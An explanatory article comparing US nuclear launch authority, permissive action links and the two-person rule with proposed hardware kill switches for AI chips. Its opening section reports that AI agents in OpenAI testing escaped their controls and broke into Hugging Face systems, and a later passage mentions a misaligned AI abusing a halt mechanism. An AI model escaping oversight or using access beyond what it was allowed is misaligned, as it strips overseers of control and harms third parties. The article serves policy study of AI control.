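# Nuclear launch authority and permissive action links as models for an emergency halt of AI chips

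## What do a nuclear launch order and an order to stop AI chips have in common?

US nuclear command is the people, procedures and equipment that let the president order the use of nuclear weapons and keep everyone else from using them. Since 2024 it has served as a model in a debate over whether and how an authorized party could remotely stop artificial intelligence (AI) chips in an emergency.

The chips in that debate are accelerators, processors designed for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Developers buy them by the thousand and install them in data centers. A hardware halt is an order that makes accelerators stop computing, whatever software they are running, or the mechanism that carries out such an order. Ordinary commercial chips usually lack this mechanism. The columnist Sharma notes in *'Kill switch'* that a manufacturer has to deliberately build in remote disablement.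 He knows of no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitted to disabling deployed chips over an export-control violation.

Interest in emergency halts for AI rose in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their intended controls and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, and "kill switch" bills followed in Congress. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to data centers, although this looks simpler than halting the chips. It also notes that on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events that severed their grid connection. A halt built into the chip is appealing partly because it would work whether or not a data center had backup power.

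A nuclear launch order and an order to halt AI chips pose the same design problem. Either might come once in decades, or never. A genuine order has to take effect quickly. A missile from Russia could reach US territory in around 30 minutes, and the Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten of those minutes to decide. An order that isn't genuine must have no effect, however convincing it looks.

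### Always and never

The nuclear form of this problem is usually called the always/never dilemma, a name that an article in War on the Rocks credits to the political scientist Peter Feaver. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, gives the official wording, which is that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason.

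Either requirement would be easy to meet alone, "always" with a weapon that has no locks and "never" with one kept in pieces in a vault. But Feaver and Geers explain in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that many measures that secure one endanger the other. Their example is predelegation, in which a president gives commanders authority in advance in case a surprise attack cuts him off. It works only if a commander already has everything he needs to issue a valid order, which also lets him make an unauthorized order look valid to everyone below him. They add a third requirement, civilian control far stricter than that over ordinary arms, and some measures that serve it make the first two harder to reconcile.

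The Department of Defense sets numerical limits for part of the "never" half. In normal conditions, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. For each credible accident before the enabling signals arrive, the limit is one in a million. These limits cover faults and accidents but not deliberate misuse, which has no failure rate. The "always" half is harder to quantify. The Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, from March 2026, describes a military measure of the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything necessary to commit a weapon. The military does not combine that measure with its figures for the reliability of the weapons, so the overall chance that an order would work remains unknown.

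Applied to a hardware halt, the rule is that accelerators must always stop when someone with the authority properly orders it, and never stop otherwise. The system can fail through a missed halt, in which the chips keep running when they need to stop, or a false halt, in which they stop when there is no emergency or on the order of someone without authority.

How strict the "never" half needs to be is debatable. In 2017, Feaver and Geers expected the dilemma to apply somewhat differently to cyber operations than to nuclear weapons, because networks are attacked constantly and the United States evidently tolerates small attacks. False halts also vary in severity. Idling a single cluster for an hour costs money, but Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that taking a widely used model away from all its customers could disrupt their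 work overnight.

OpenAI already accepts small false halts. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a procedure under which responders who receive an alert about an agent must pause its activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. If they are still unsure by then, they pause it. Nobody would run a missile force under an equivalent rule that required a launch in case of doubt. But OpenAI is pausing its own systems and bears the consequences of its own mistakes. An order that stopped other people's chips would need much stronger protection against false halts.

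### Four functions in one order

A nuclear launch involves four functions that different people and devices perform: deciding, proving that the order is genuine, unlocking the equipment, and carrying the order out. People treat these as a single function when they speak of a red button, or of a president who carries "the nuclear codes".

Under the rule of sole authority, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and he needs nobody's agreement. The Congressional Research Service states that neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president's chief military adviser, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the "chain of command".

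The card that the president carries, the "biscuit", serves the second function. Its code confirms to the command center that the person on the line is the president, but it does not unlock anything. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) calls the belief that the president holds the nuclear codes a common misconception. The launch crews never speak to the president, so they need separate proof that the order is genuine. They receive an emergency action message (EAM), the short coded message that carries the order to the forces, and compare its codes with those on a card from their own safe.

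A permissive action link, or PAL, is a device that blocks the arming or launch of a nuclear weapon until someone enters the right code. It checks only the code, so other parts of the system must establish whether the president gave an order. People may confuse unlocking a weapon with authenticating an order partly because the emergency action message (EAM) reportedly contains the codes for both in about 150 characters.

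Crews carry out the order. Each land-based missile crew has two officers, who turn their launch keys simultaneously at the set time. Under a broader two-person rule, at least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has access to the weapons, and each must be able to spot an incorrect or unauthorized act by the other.

US doctrine divides nuclear command and control differently. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists five functions: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. The first three continue whether or not an order is given. Force direction covers everything that puts a decision into effect. This category is too broad for a comparison with chips because it groups together proof of identity, locks and crews, which fail in different ways.

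Much of the argument over AI kill switches concerns the first function. The Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, in *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026), contrasts two of the American bills. The bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the secretary of homeland security, together with other agencies, order an intervention when catastrophe threatens, while Senator John Kennedy's would leave the switch mainly with developers. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds the proposals dangerously unclear about who would act, what they would shut off and when they would be justified. Colgan and colleagues object instead that the proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

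A launch order and a halt order must both be proven genuine before they are carried out, and for a halt sent over a network, this may be the hardest part. A launch officer who receives a strange order can at least consult the officer beside him, but an AI chip has only the message itself to check.

### Signatures and thresholds

The standard tool for such a check is a digital signature. The signer holds a pair of linked numbers, a secret key and a public key. Software combines the secret key with the text of the order to produce another number, the signature, which the signer sends with the order. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature fits both the key and the text. The test fails if someone has changed even one character of the order, and nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes without the secret key.

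A digital signature has an advantage over a code on a card because anyone who reads the code can use it, while a signature is valid only for the order it came with. The chip also needs to store only the public key, which cannot be used to forge a signature. However, checking the signature shows only that someone used the secret key to sign that order. The order will pass even if the key was stolen, or if its rightful holder was mistaken or acting under threat. A copy of an old order will also pass unless the order includes a date or serial number for the chip to check.

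With a single secret key, one person has sole authority to issue the order. Under a k-of-n threshold, n people hold keys, and the order becomes valid once any k of them have signed. Requiring all n signatures gives every holder a veto.

Missile crews already use a threshold system with physical keys. Knight-Boyle describes squadrons of 50 missiles and five crews, in which each crew "votes" by turning its keys and two votes are enough to launch. The missiles would still launch if the other three crews, six officers in total, refused. Such a low threshold favors "always". The vote is also entirely part of the last of the four functions, and gives nobody a share in the president's decision.

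### A start switch for training runs

The nuclear comparison entered AI policy through a proposal to use signatures in this way. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) surveyed ways governments might regulate AI through its hardware, including multiparty control over risky training runs. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, universities and research institutes.

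Chipmakers would modify the hardware and software of AI chips so that the chips start a workload only after all the designated parties have cryptographically signed it. Before a developer could start a very large run, these parties would assess its risk and then sign or refuse. They might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. This is an n-of-n threshold on what the paper calls a metaphorical "start switch".

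The survey describes the idea as "future-oriented, speculative" and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. It also notes that its co-authors differed significantly over which of its mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

Their main worry was that multiparty control could give enormous power to every party with a veto, even though it also diffuses power by preventing any one actor from starting a run with huge consequences for everyone else. They observe that well-meant policies giving many stakeholders a veto have blocked desirable progress, including progress towards the policies' own goals. A veto holder also has to know enough about a run to judge it, but a developer may have good reason to keep the details secret. They suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that establish a claim about a run without revealing the information behind it.

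Sastry and colleagues cited PALs as a precedent for such a drastic scheme, describing them as systems that require several authorized people to unlock a nuclear weapon. This description combines two safeguards. The Department of Defense's definition of a PAL mentions a prescribed code or combination but does not require several people, and the handbook treats the two-person rule separately, as a procedure.

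That slip matters less than the kind of switch they had in mind, which was one that starts chips. PALs are a good comparison for that purpose, because a weapon stays inert without its code just as a chip would stay idle without its signatures. But a stop order applies to chips that are already running, and they keep running if no order arrives. The rule that all parties must sign lets any one of them keep a start switch off, but if it applied to a stop order, any one of them could keep the chips running by refusing to sign or just failing to respond. Some nuclear weapons do have something closer to a stop switch, a command disablement system that lets a person make the warhead inoperable, but it is separate from the PAL.

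Sastry and colleagues discuss something closer to a halt in the passage just before, but cite no nuclear precedent for it. Under what they call hardware-based remote enforcement, a chip would hold a digital license that a regulator renews periodically, and the chip would stop or slow down if the license expired. Withholding a renewal would therefore serve as a stop order, but it would take effect only when the license ran out. They warn that malicious actors, or even a misaligned AI system, could cause a false halt by using the mechanism to disable computing infrastructure, with large financial losses and, in some scenarios, a risk to human safety.

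Industrial safety may offer a closer precedent for an emergency halt than the military does. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points to the emergency systems that halt processes at refineries and chemical plants when hazardous conditions appear. Such a system can act on its own on-site sensors, whereas a hardware halt would act on a message from far away that an adversary has every reason to forge. Nuclear command has decades of experience with that part of the problem.

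## How does a US launch order get from the president to the weapons?

The United States designed its launch procedure for a surprise attack, in which the military has to reach the president, get a decision and send it to the forces before the first warheads land. A president who wanted to use nuclear weapons without being attacked would go through much the same procedure, but the officers who took the call would have time to ask questions. Peter Feaver describes the first case as the military waking up the president and the second as the president waking up the military. Both cases use the same equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it consists of 250 separate ground, air and space systems.

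### From warning to decision

Much of the work happens before any crisis. According to Knight-Boyle, each president issues new guidance, or keeps the existing guidance, on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn this into more detailed instructions, and military planners match weapons to targets. Lawyers check the resulting strike options against the law of armed conflict. The options go into a "black book" that stays near the president, and planners at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces, keep them current. For example, if Russia dismantled some missile silos under a treaty, the planners would remove them from the targets. The book used to be a heavy set of war plans. Planners cut it down to a list, which one former military aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu, after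 Jimmy Carter complained that nobody could use the book quickly.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out minute by minute what would follow a Russian missile launch. Within about a minute, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rising missiles. They send the data to STRATCOM, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. By the fourth minute, warning teams at STRATCOM and NORAD must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. If their confidence is medium or high, the president is notified.

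The president then joins an emergency conference to establish what is happening. General Robert Kehler, a former commander of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that advisers first try to confirm the warning against intelligence, then more senior people join, and the president comes in if necessary. In a massive surprise attack, the officers on duty would probably bring him in immediately. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs and ten other senior advisers and commanders would also join if they could get on the line in time. Blair notes that they sometimes haven't managed this in exercises and real events, and that the chairman only listens unless the president asks for his view.

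Ground radars provide a second kind of evidence about ten minutes after launch. They work on a different physical principle from the infrared satellites, so a single fault is unlikely to affect both. But in Blair's timeline, the STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and his options before the radars detect anything. The confirmation arrives while the president is deliberating, and he is not required to wait for it.

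Once the president wants to discuss strike options, the officer in charge of the war room convenes a more formal nuclear decision conference to select, communicate and authenticate an order. The president can choose an option from the black book or ask STRATCOM for a new one. Planners could prepare a small new strike fairly quickly, with a shortened legal review, but they would not have time in a crisis to plan one involving hundreds of weapons. The president can also hold fire. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that US forces could absorb an attack and still retaliate with their surviving weapons.

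### The football, the biscuit and the order

A military officer follows the president everywhere with the "football", a briefcase that weighs about 40 pounds. It holds the black book and secure communications equipment so the president can give an order from anywhere, but it has no button that fires a missile.

When the president announces his choice, the war room challenges him to identify himself, and he answers with the code on the biscuit. The exchange takes half a minute in Blair's timeline. The code only establishes who is speaking, and no second official has to identify himself. The Congressional Research Service (2024) noted that the defense secretary might help confirm that the order came from the president, but that an officer in the war room could do this instead.

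Bill Clinton reportedly lost the card for months. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in a pocket, and the FBI later recovered it from the trash. A stranger who found either card could have tried to impersonate the president but could not have unlocked a missile with it. The more serious risk was that the president might have been unable to prove his identity when he needed to.

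The war room then turns his decision into an emergency action message (EAM). According to Blair, the message contains the chosen option, the time of launch, and the codes for authenticating the order and unlocking the weapons. The president never handles the unlocking codes, and the crews don't have them in advance. The Department of Defense states in its handbook that missile, submarine and bomber crews all depend on a code sent from outside. The war room sends the message directly to all of these crews and copies the rest of the nuclear chain of command.

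This procedure divides the means of launching a weapon among the president, who can prove his identity; the war room, which can supply the unlocking codes; and the crews, who have the missiles and launch keys. The war room's staff may still be the most dangerous insiders, because anyone who can compose a genuine order can presumably also compose a false one that the crews would accept. An honest mistake could also start there. Blair says he personally knows of an exercise in which STRATCOM, which relays the war room's orders, mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. The people who held the signing keys for a hardware halt would be in a similar position to the war room's staff.

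An enemy would have good reason to destroy the war room first, so other centers can take over its work. Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, lists lasting control of the surviving forces among the system's basic functions. An alternate center near Camp David, Maryland, is formally next in line, followed by an airborne command post. Blair, however, expects that STRATCOM's headquarters would step in because it is always on high alert and better equipped. Another aircraft, the E-6B, can relay orders to missile crews, submarines and bombers. Each backup makes a genuine order more likely to get through, but also adds a place where a false order could originate.

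### How long each step takes

The crews receive the message within seconds and authenticate it with the card from their safe, which is part of the Sealed Authenticator System. A land-based missile crew then enters the number of the strike plan into its computers, which switch the missiles' aim from the open ocean, their peacetime setting, to their wartime targets. The crew unlocks the missiles with the codes from the message and turns its keys at the stated time.

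On a submarine, the captain and executive officer open a safe to get the "fire-control" key. Knight-Boyle reports that a launch requires four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer.

| Step | Estimated time | Who gives the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flight of a long-range missile from Russia | About 30 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
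| President's decision | Under 10 minutes | Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service |
| Composing and sending the order | About 1 minute | Knight-Boyle |
| Land-based missiles, from order to firing | As little as 2 minutes | Blair, repeated by Knight-Boyle |
| Submarine missiles, from order to readiness | About 15 minutes | Knight-Boyle |

These estimates are less independent than they look. Knight-Boyle takes the two-minute figure from Blair, and in 2024 the Congressional Research Service's primer on launch authority included Blair's claim that the war room would carry out an order in "a minute or so". The current version omits that quotation. Blair's 2019 timeline allows two minutes to compose and send the order, and seven for the president to deliberate. Reagan recalled in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to deliberate.

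Whichever figures are right, the schedule has almost no slack. In Blair's timeline, the president announces his decision about 17 minutes after the Russian launch. US land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. If the president took five minutes longer, the last of those US missiles would be due to leave after the first warheads had exploded. The timeline also assumes that the attack comes from Russian territory. The Congressional Research Service estimates that missiles from submarines near the US coast might arrive in half the time, before the president in Blair's timeline has decided.

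US submarines don't need this haste. In Blair's timeline, they start firing between minutes 35 and 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and bombers based in the United States start attacking 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch. The rush is necessary because an attack could destroy the land-based missiles in their silos and might leave the command system unable to send an order.

Most of the half hour is spent finding out what is happening and deciding what to do. Only about five minutes pass between the president's decision and the first launch, so faster machinery could save very little time. The same might be true of a hardware halt if people had to confirm an emergency before signing the order. OpenAI's responders have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause an agent, which is about as long as nuclear command has for the whole process.

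### Two people in custody and at launch

The two-person rule applies throughout a weapon's life, not just at launch. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 3150.02* (2014), a manual on nuclear weapon safety, applies it to "any operation with a nuclear weapon" and to certain components. Each person must be able to spot the other's errors, so a guard who couldn't follow what a technician was doing would not count as the second person. The U.S. Air Force designates "no-lone zones" where nobody may work without a qualified partner.

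The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) keeps people who know how to defeat the safeguards off any two-person team that could give access to a weapon. It excludes anyone with access to Sigma 14, a category of secrets about how someone might deliberately cause an unauthorized nuclear explosion, including methods of bypassing the safeguards.

The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* allows Air Force personnel to break the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or the security of a weapon, but a war plan exercise doesn't count as an emergency. The Department of Defense's manual also permits departures from its safety rules in emergencies, but even then nobody may expend a nuclear weapon without a valid, properly authenticated order.

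During maintenance, the second person mainly watches and can raise the alarm, but at launch that person also has to act. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the keys in a missile launch center are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed. If either officer refuses, that crew casts no launch vote.

This arrangement works best against someone who has to be physically present, because an intruder who reaches a system through a network has no partner beside him to notice what he is doing. In the Department of Defense's announcement of the 2024 update, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, an official said the nuclear surety standards had not changed substantively since 1960. The updated standards explicitly cover unauthorized actions "by physical or digital means". A halt order sent to chips over a network would be exposed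 to digital attack from the start.

### The missile crews' vote

Each squadron of land-based missiles has five crews, and votes from two of them are enough to launch. This is equivalent to a 2-of-5 threshold in digital signatures, with each vote requiring two people. Knight-Boyle takes the figures from a graphic that Bloomberg published in 2017.

The threshold protects against a single rogue crew, because its two officers together cast only one of the two votes needed. Two rogue crews would have enough votes, but they would also have to get past the coded locks, and crews normally receive the unlocking codes only in a launch order.

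It also protects against refusal. Withholding votes would stop a launch only if at least four of the five crews abstained. One officer is enough to make a crew abstain, so four officers could stop a launch if each were in a different crew.

The voting threshold strongly affects both the risk that a genuine order fails and the risk that the squadron reaches the threshold without an order. Suppose each of the five crews has a probability *p* of failing to vote for a genuine order, whether through refusal, equipment failure or death, and that the crews fail independently. Under the two-vote rule, the order fails if fewer than two crews vote, which has a probability of *p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*). If *p* is one in ten, fewer than one in 2,000 orders would fail, compared with about 41 percent if all five votes were required. If each crew also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of voting without an order,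 the squadron would have about a one-in-200 chance of reaching a one-vote threshold and about a one-in-100,000 chance of reaching a two-vote threshold.

These probabilities are invented, and the weakest assumption is that the crews act independently. All five crews receive the same message, so anything that made one crew doubt it could make the others doubt it too. Shared sympathies or a shared deception could also produce several rogue votes at once. The vote isn't a reliable final veto either, because the E-6B aircraft can launch the missiles if the crews' control centers are out of action.

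### When the president makes the first call

US policy permits the first use of nuclear weapons, so a president doesn't need to wait for an attack. IDA, a research institute that works for the Department of Defense, notes that a president might have only minutes to decide in some circumstances and hours or days in others. A president who ordered a launch outside a crisis would face no deadline.

Knight-Boyle asked Kehler how he would have responded to such a call as commander of STRATCOM. Kehler said he would first have asked his operations center why the president was waking him up about nuclear weapons. He would then have considered whether the situation met the US government's declared standard for nuclear use, which is that circumstances are extreme and vital national interests are at stake. A crisis or war with a nuclear-armed adversary would provide what he calls an "entering argument"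 for the conversation. Without one, he believes, whoever received the order would have a responsibility to ask for more information. The war room would probably also convene an emergency conference, which would bring in more people with questions.

Kehler is describing a delay, not a veto. He says the military had ways to carry out the president's wishes if the president had a clear reason to be discussing nuclear weapons. Officers must refuse an order only if it is illegal. Kehler has written that military law requires them to obey lawful orders from a competent authority. An officer who thought a strike was lawful but disastrous could argue against it, but would then have to carry it out.

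Under the law of armed conflict, a strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts on these points to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. The president might accept a smaller strike or a different target. Refusing would be particularly hard if he had chosen an option from the black book, because lawyers would already have reviewed it. An objecting officer would have to argue that the circumstances made an approved plan unlawful. Knight-Boyle finds considerable legal ambiguity about how far the president's authority to strike first extends when Congress has not declared war.

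Kehler's account is reassuring about a president who orders a strike out of the blue, but it depends on what particular officers would do, and it concerns senior officers who can speak to the president. A missile crew can't question him, and the message it receives contains a plan, a time and two sets of codes, according to Blair's list, but no reason for the strike or legal basis for it. The crew might know from the news that a crisis was under way, but they would have about two minutes and no way to judge whether the strike was necessary or proportionate. They can check that the order is authentic, but an illegal order would pass that check if the war room had sent it in the proper form. A refusal on legal grounds would therefore have to come from the few people who deal with the president before the message goes out. During an attack they would have only minutes to object, and the incoming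 missiles would make it much harder to argue that a response was unlawful.

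## What does a permissive action link do?

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock meant to stop a launch crew, or anyone who captures a nuclear weapon, from using it without authorization. It does not stop a crew from refusing an order. Sandia Lab News, the newspaper of the US weapons laboratory that developed PALs, describes them as an engineered barrier against an unauthorized person who has already obtained a weapon.

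Much of the design remains secret. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, has assembled a public account at Columbia University from declassified papers, congressional testimony and earlier studies. He quotes a 1961 memo in which Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory explains the principle. A small decoder inside the weapon would interrupt the arming circuits, which prepare it to detonate. The decoder would complete the circuits only after receiving the right signal through a connector that the crew could reach.

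The code only unlocks the weapon, and the crew still has to arm and deliver it. If a broken radio link stops the code from arriving, the PAL keeps the weapon locked.

### From combination locks to 12-digit codes

The first locks were mechanical, and some blocked the space where the crew had to insert a firing component. Later locks were electromechanical switches, followed by partly electronic devices. The table draws on Bellovin's account and on a declassified Department of Energy sheet that The President and the Bomb reproduces.

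| Lock | Code | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | On some models, two people could each hold half of the code |
| Category A | One 4-digit code | An electromechanical switch for missile warheads |
| Category B | One 4-digit code | Control from an aircraft cockpit, relocking and code changes; later models limited wrong tries |
| Category D | Six 6-digit codes | Separate codes for different groups of weapons, for training and for disabling |
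| Category F | 12 digits | Longer codes, with functions otherwise similar to Category D |

A short code protects a weapon only if a thief can't keep guessing. There are a million possible six-digit codes, so if six of them unlock a weapon, a random guess has about a one-in-167,000 chance of success. With a hypothetical limit of five guesses, the chance would rise to about one in 33,000. Stein and Feaver, in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, a 1987 study that Bellovin quotes, reported that too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock would permanently disable a weapon with a Category D or F lock, which would then have to go back to the factory. This feature works against the "always" requirement, because a crew that repeatedly mistyped a genuine code could disable its own weapon.

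Stein and Feaver also reported a belief that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory couldn't detonate the weapon without the code. Outsiders can't test this. Admiral Gerald Miller had been more cautious in 1976, telling Congress that PALs "reduce the probability" of an unauthorized detonation.

With several codes, commanders can unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked. Crews can also practice with a training code that produces a realistic response without unlocking anything. The Department of Defense treats command disablement as a separate system, but in Bellovin's account some Category D codes also disable the weapon. The same device can therefore accept one code that unlocks the weapon and a different code that disables it.

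PAL codes are much shorter than digital signatures, which matters when radio links are slow. Bellovin notes that the length of signatures would be a drawback in launch orders, because one type of radio link to submarines carried only about one bit a minute. At that rate, a common 512-bit signature would have taken more than eight hours to arrive. Data center networks are fast enough to avoid this problem.

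Donald Cotter, a former Pentagon official quoted by Bellovin, explained that storing the codes in too many places could compromise control, while an enemy could destroy them all if they were stored in too few. According to Bellovin, the military distributes PAL codes fairly widely, though not to the commanders of individual weapons, and restricts access to the codes that authenticate an order much more.

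### Locks and safety devices

A permissive action link (PAL) is a security device, meant to resist attempts to use a weapon without permission. Nuclear weapons also have safety devices, which prevent fires, crashes and electrical faults from causing a detonation. Both interrupt the path to detonation, so people easily confuse them.

Modern weapons isolate the parts essential for detonation behind a barrier with small openings. A switch called a "strong link" blocks each opening and responds only to a very specific input. One strong link requires a deliberate signal from the operator, and another requires the motion of a normal flight, such as a missile's acceleration and free fall. "Weak links" are components that fail early and permanently in abnormal conditions. For example, one might melt in a fire and leave the weapon unable to detonate.

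According to the physicist Sidney Drell, whom Bellovin quotes, tests and analyses give confidence that one strong link will fail to isolate the warhead in fewer than one accident in a thousand. There are two strong links because, if they fail independently, both would fail in fewer than one accident in a million, which meets the Department of Defense's limit.

The operator's signal to a strong link resembles a code, but it doesn't have to be secret. Engineers chose a pattern that a short circuit or lightning strike would be extremely unlikely to produce, and the pattern is usually unclassified. A PAL code must stay secret because it offers no protection once the wrong person knows it. A PAL can't replace safety devices such as strong links in a crash, but those devices wouldn't stop a trained crew that followed the normal procedure without an order.

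### US weapons on allied airfields

The locks were a response to how the United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe. Around 1960, it stored them at the bases of its NATO allies and, under sharing arrangements, loaded some onto allied aircraft. US soldiers formally had custody, but Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* calls these forces "token" and notes that nothing physical would have stopped an ally from seizing the weapons in a crisis.

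Agnew saw this in late 1960, when he toured the storage sites with members of Congress. At one airfield, German fighter-bombers stood armed with nuclear weapons that their pilots virtually controlled. The US relied on one young American soldier with a gun to keep control of them. Agnew asked him what he would do if the pilots ran out and prepared to take off without permission. According to Agnew's later recollection, related in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014), the sentry was unsure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the weapons. In a version that Bellovin reprints, the sentry planned to shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

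President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reviewed the options in a memo of May 29, 1962, which accompanies the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He listed four possible aims for a lock, in order of increasing difficulty:

1. stopping an individual "psychotic";
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of US control;
3. preventing unauthorized use by US or allied forces during high tension or combat;
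4. making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Existing safeguards partly met the first aim. The fourth would require further work on weapons that destroyed themselves if someone tampered with them. Wiesner recommended starting with the available equipment, which he expected to give "probably decisive" protection against disturbed individuals and to deter unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons. His review did not cover legal or political control.

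He set out five programs. The smallest would cover the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept ready for rapid takeoff. Engineers could finish it by June 1963. The largest would cover all nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, including those for US forces. It would cost about $23 million and be finished in August 1964. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy chose the largest program in Memorandum 160 and ordered urgent research into more advanced locks.

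The need became obvious four months later, in the Cuban missile crisis. Some weapons already had PALs, but the Jupiters in Turkey did not. Turkey controlled the missiles, though not their warheads. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the US commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission.

### Why the military resisted

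Military leaders feared that a lock could stop a weapon from working in war. The Joint Chiefs doubted that any single device could improve both safety and readiness. As a concession, engineers changed the device's name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link" because it sounded less restrictive.

Wiesner thought the hardware was simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable. He acknowledged that a weapon wouldn't work if its combination failed to arrive from headquarters, but argued that a headquarters able to send an order to fire should also be able to send a number. If circumstances demanded, headquarters could release the combination to the US officer guarding the weapon, which would return both readiness and control to their 1962 levels. This option made the lock easier to accept, but it also made the lock's value depend on commanders continuing to withhold the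 code.

The military eventually saw an advantage in PALs. In a crisis, commanders could disperse locked weapons to make them harder to destroy in one attack, without giving up control over their use. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) describes this argument as especially strong for West Germany, where Soviet forces might quickly have overrun units with nuclear weapons near the border. A desperate junior officer there might also have fired without permission.

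Bellovin concludes that PALs addressed physical capture and had nothing to do with American launch officers. Wiesner's memo doesn't fully support him, because its third aim includes preventing unauthorized use by "our own" forces. But the memo was about weapons in Europe, and neither it nor Kennedy's order covered missile crews in the United States.

### From Europe to the submarines

PALs spread slowly despite strong backing. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the European program among the government's most urgent projects. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *National Security Action Memoranda*, President Johnson later required PALs on every nuclear weapon deployed to NATO Europe, then on weapons at certain other forward sites.

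In 1974, two NATO members, probably Greece and Turkey, fought each other. By Bellovin's account, the US defense secretary discovered that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs, and that some commanders in those countries wanted the weapons. It took another two years to put a lock on every weapon in the program. In 1981, about half of the US nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

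Bombers and land-based missiles in the United States received a related safeguard, called use control, in 1976 and 1977. A PAL is part of the weapon, whereas a use control device governs the aircraft, missile or launch system that delivers it. B-1 bombers had both. When they were on alert, crews unlocked the PALs before takeoff, but a coded switch kept the crews from releasing the bombs until they received authorization.

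The Navy resisted PALs longest. Its submarines were hard to capture and hard to reach by radio, and no foreign forces had custody of their weapons. The Navy relied instead on several keys and a procedure that involved most of the crew. In 1992, a government commission recommended locking a critical component of the launch system in an onboard safe, which the crew could open only with a combination sent from outside with the launch authorization. The Naval Submarine League classifies this as use control rather than a PAL, because it locks one component of the system instead of each weapon.

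The Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Press Release, September 22, 1994*, announced a recommendation that every US nuclear weapon system, including submarines, have coded control devices by 1997. The Navy finished installing its device by October 1997. Until then, for more than three decades, US ballistic missile submarines could launch without a code from outside. The Navy had accepted this risk because it worried more about losing contact with its submarines than about a crew acting alone.

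### The dispute over eight zeros

The Air Force had its own way of avoiding dependence on an outside code, and the dispute over it concerns Minuteman, the land-based missile that the United States began deploying in 1962. Kennedy's order hadn't covered the missile, and in August 1963 the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on PALs until officials had considered a feasibility report.

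Robert McNamara, the defense secretary at the time, nevertheless believed that he had personally ensured their installation. Blair (2004), a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, describes in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* how he told McNamara that the locks were there but that everyone knew the combination, 00000000. Crews had to check, as part of the launch checklist, that nobody had accidentally dialed in a digit other than zero. McNamara replied that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged". According to Blair, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, used the zeros because it worried more about delaying a wartime launch than about an unauthorized one.

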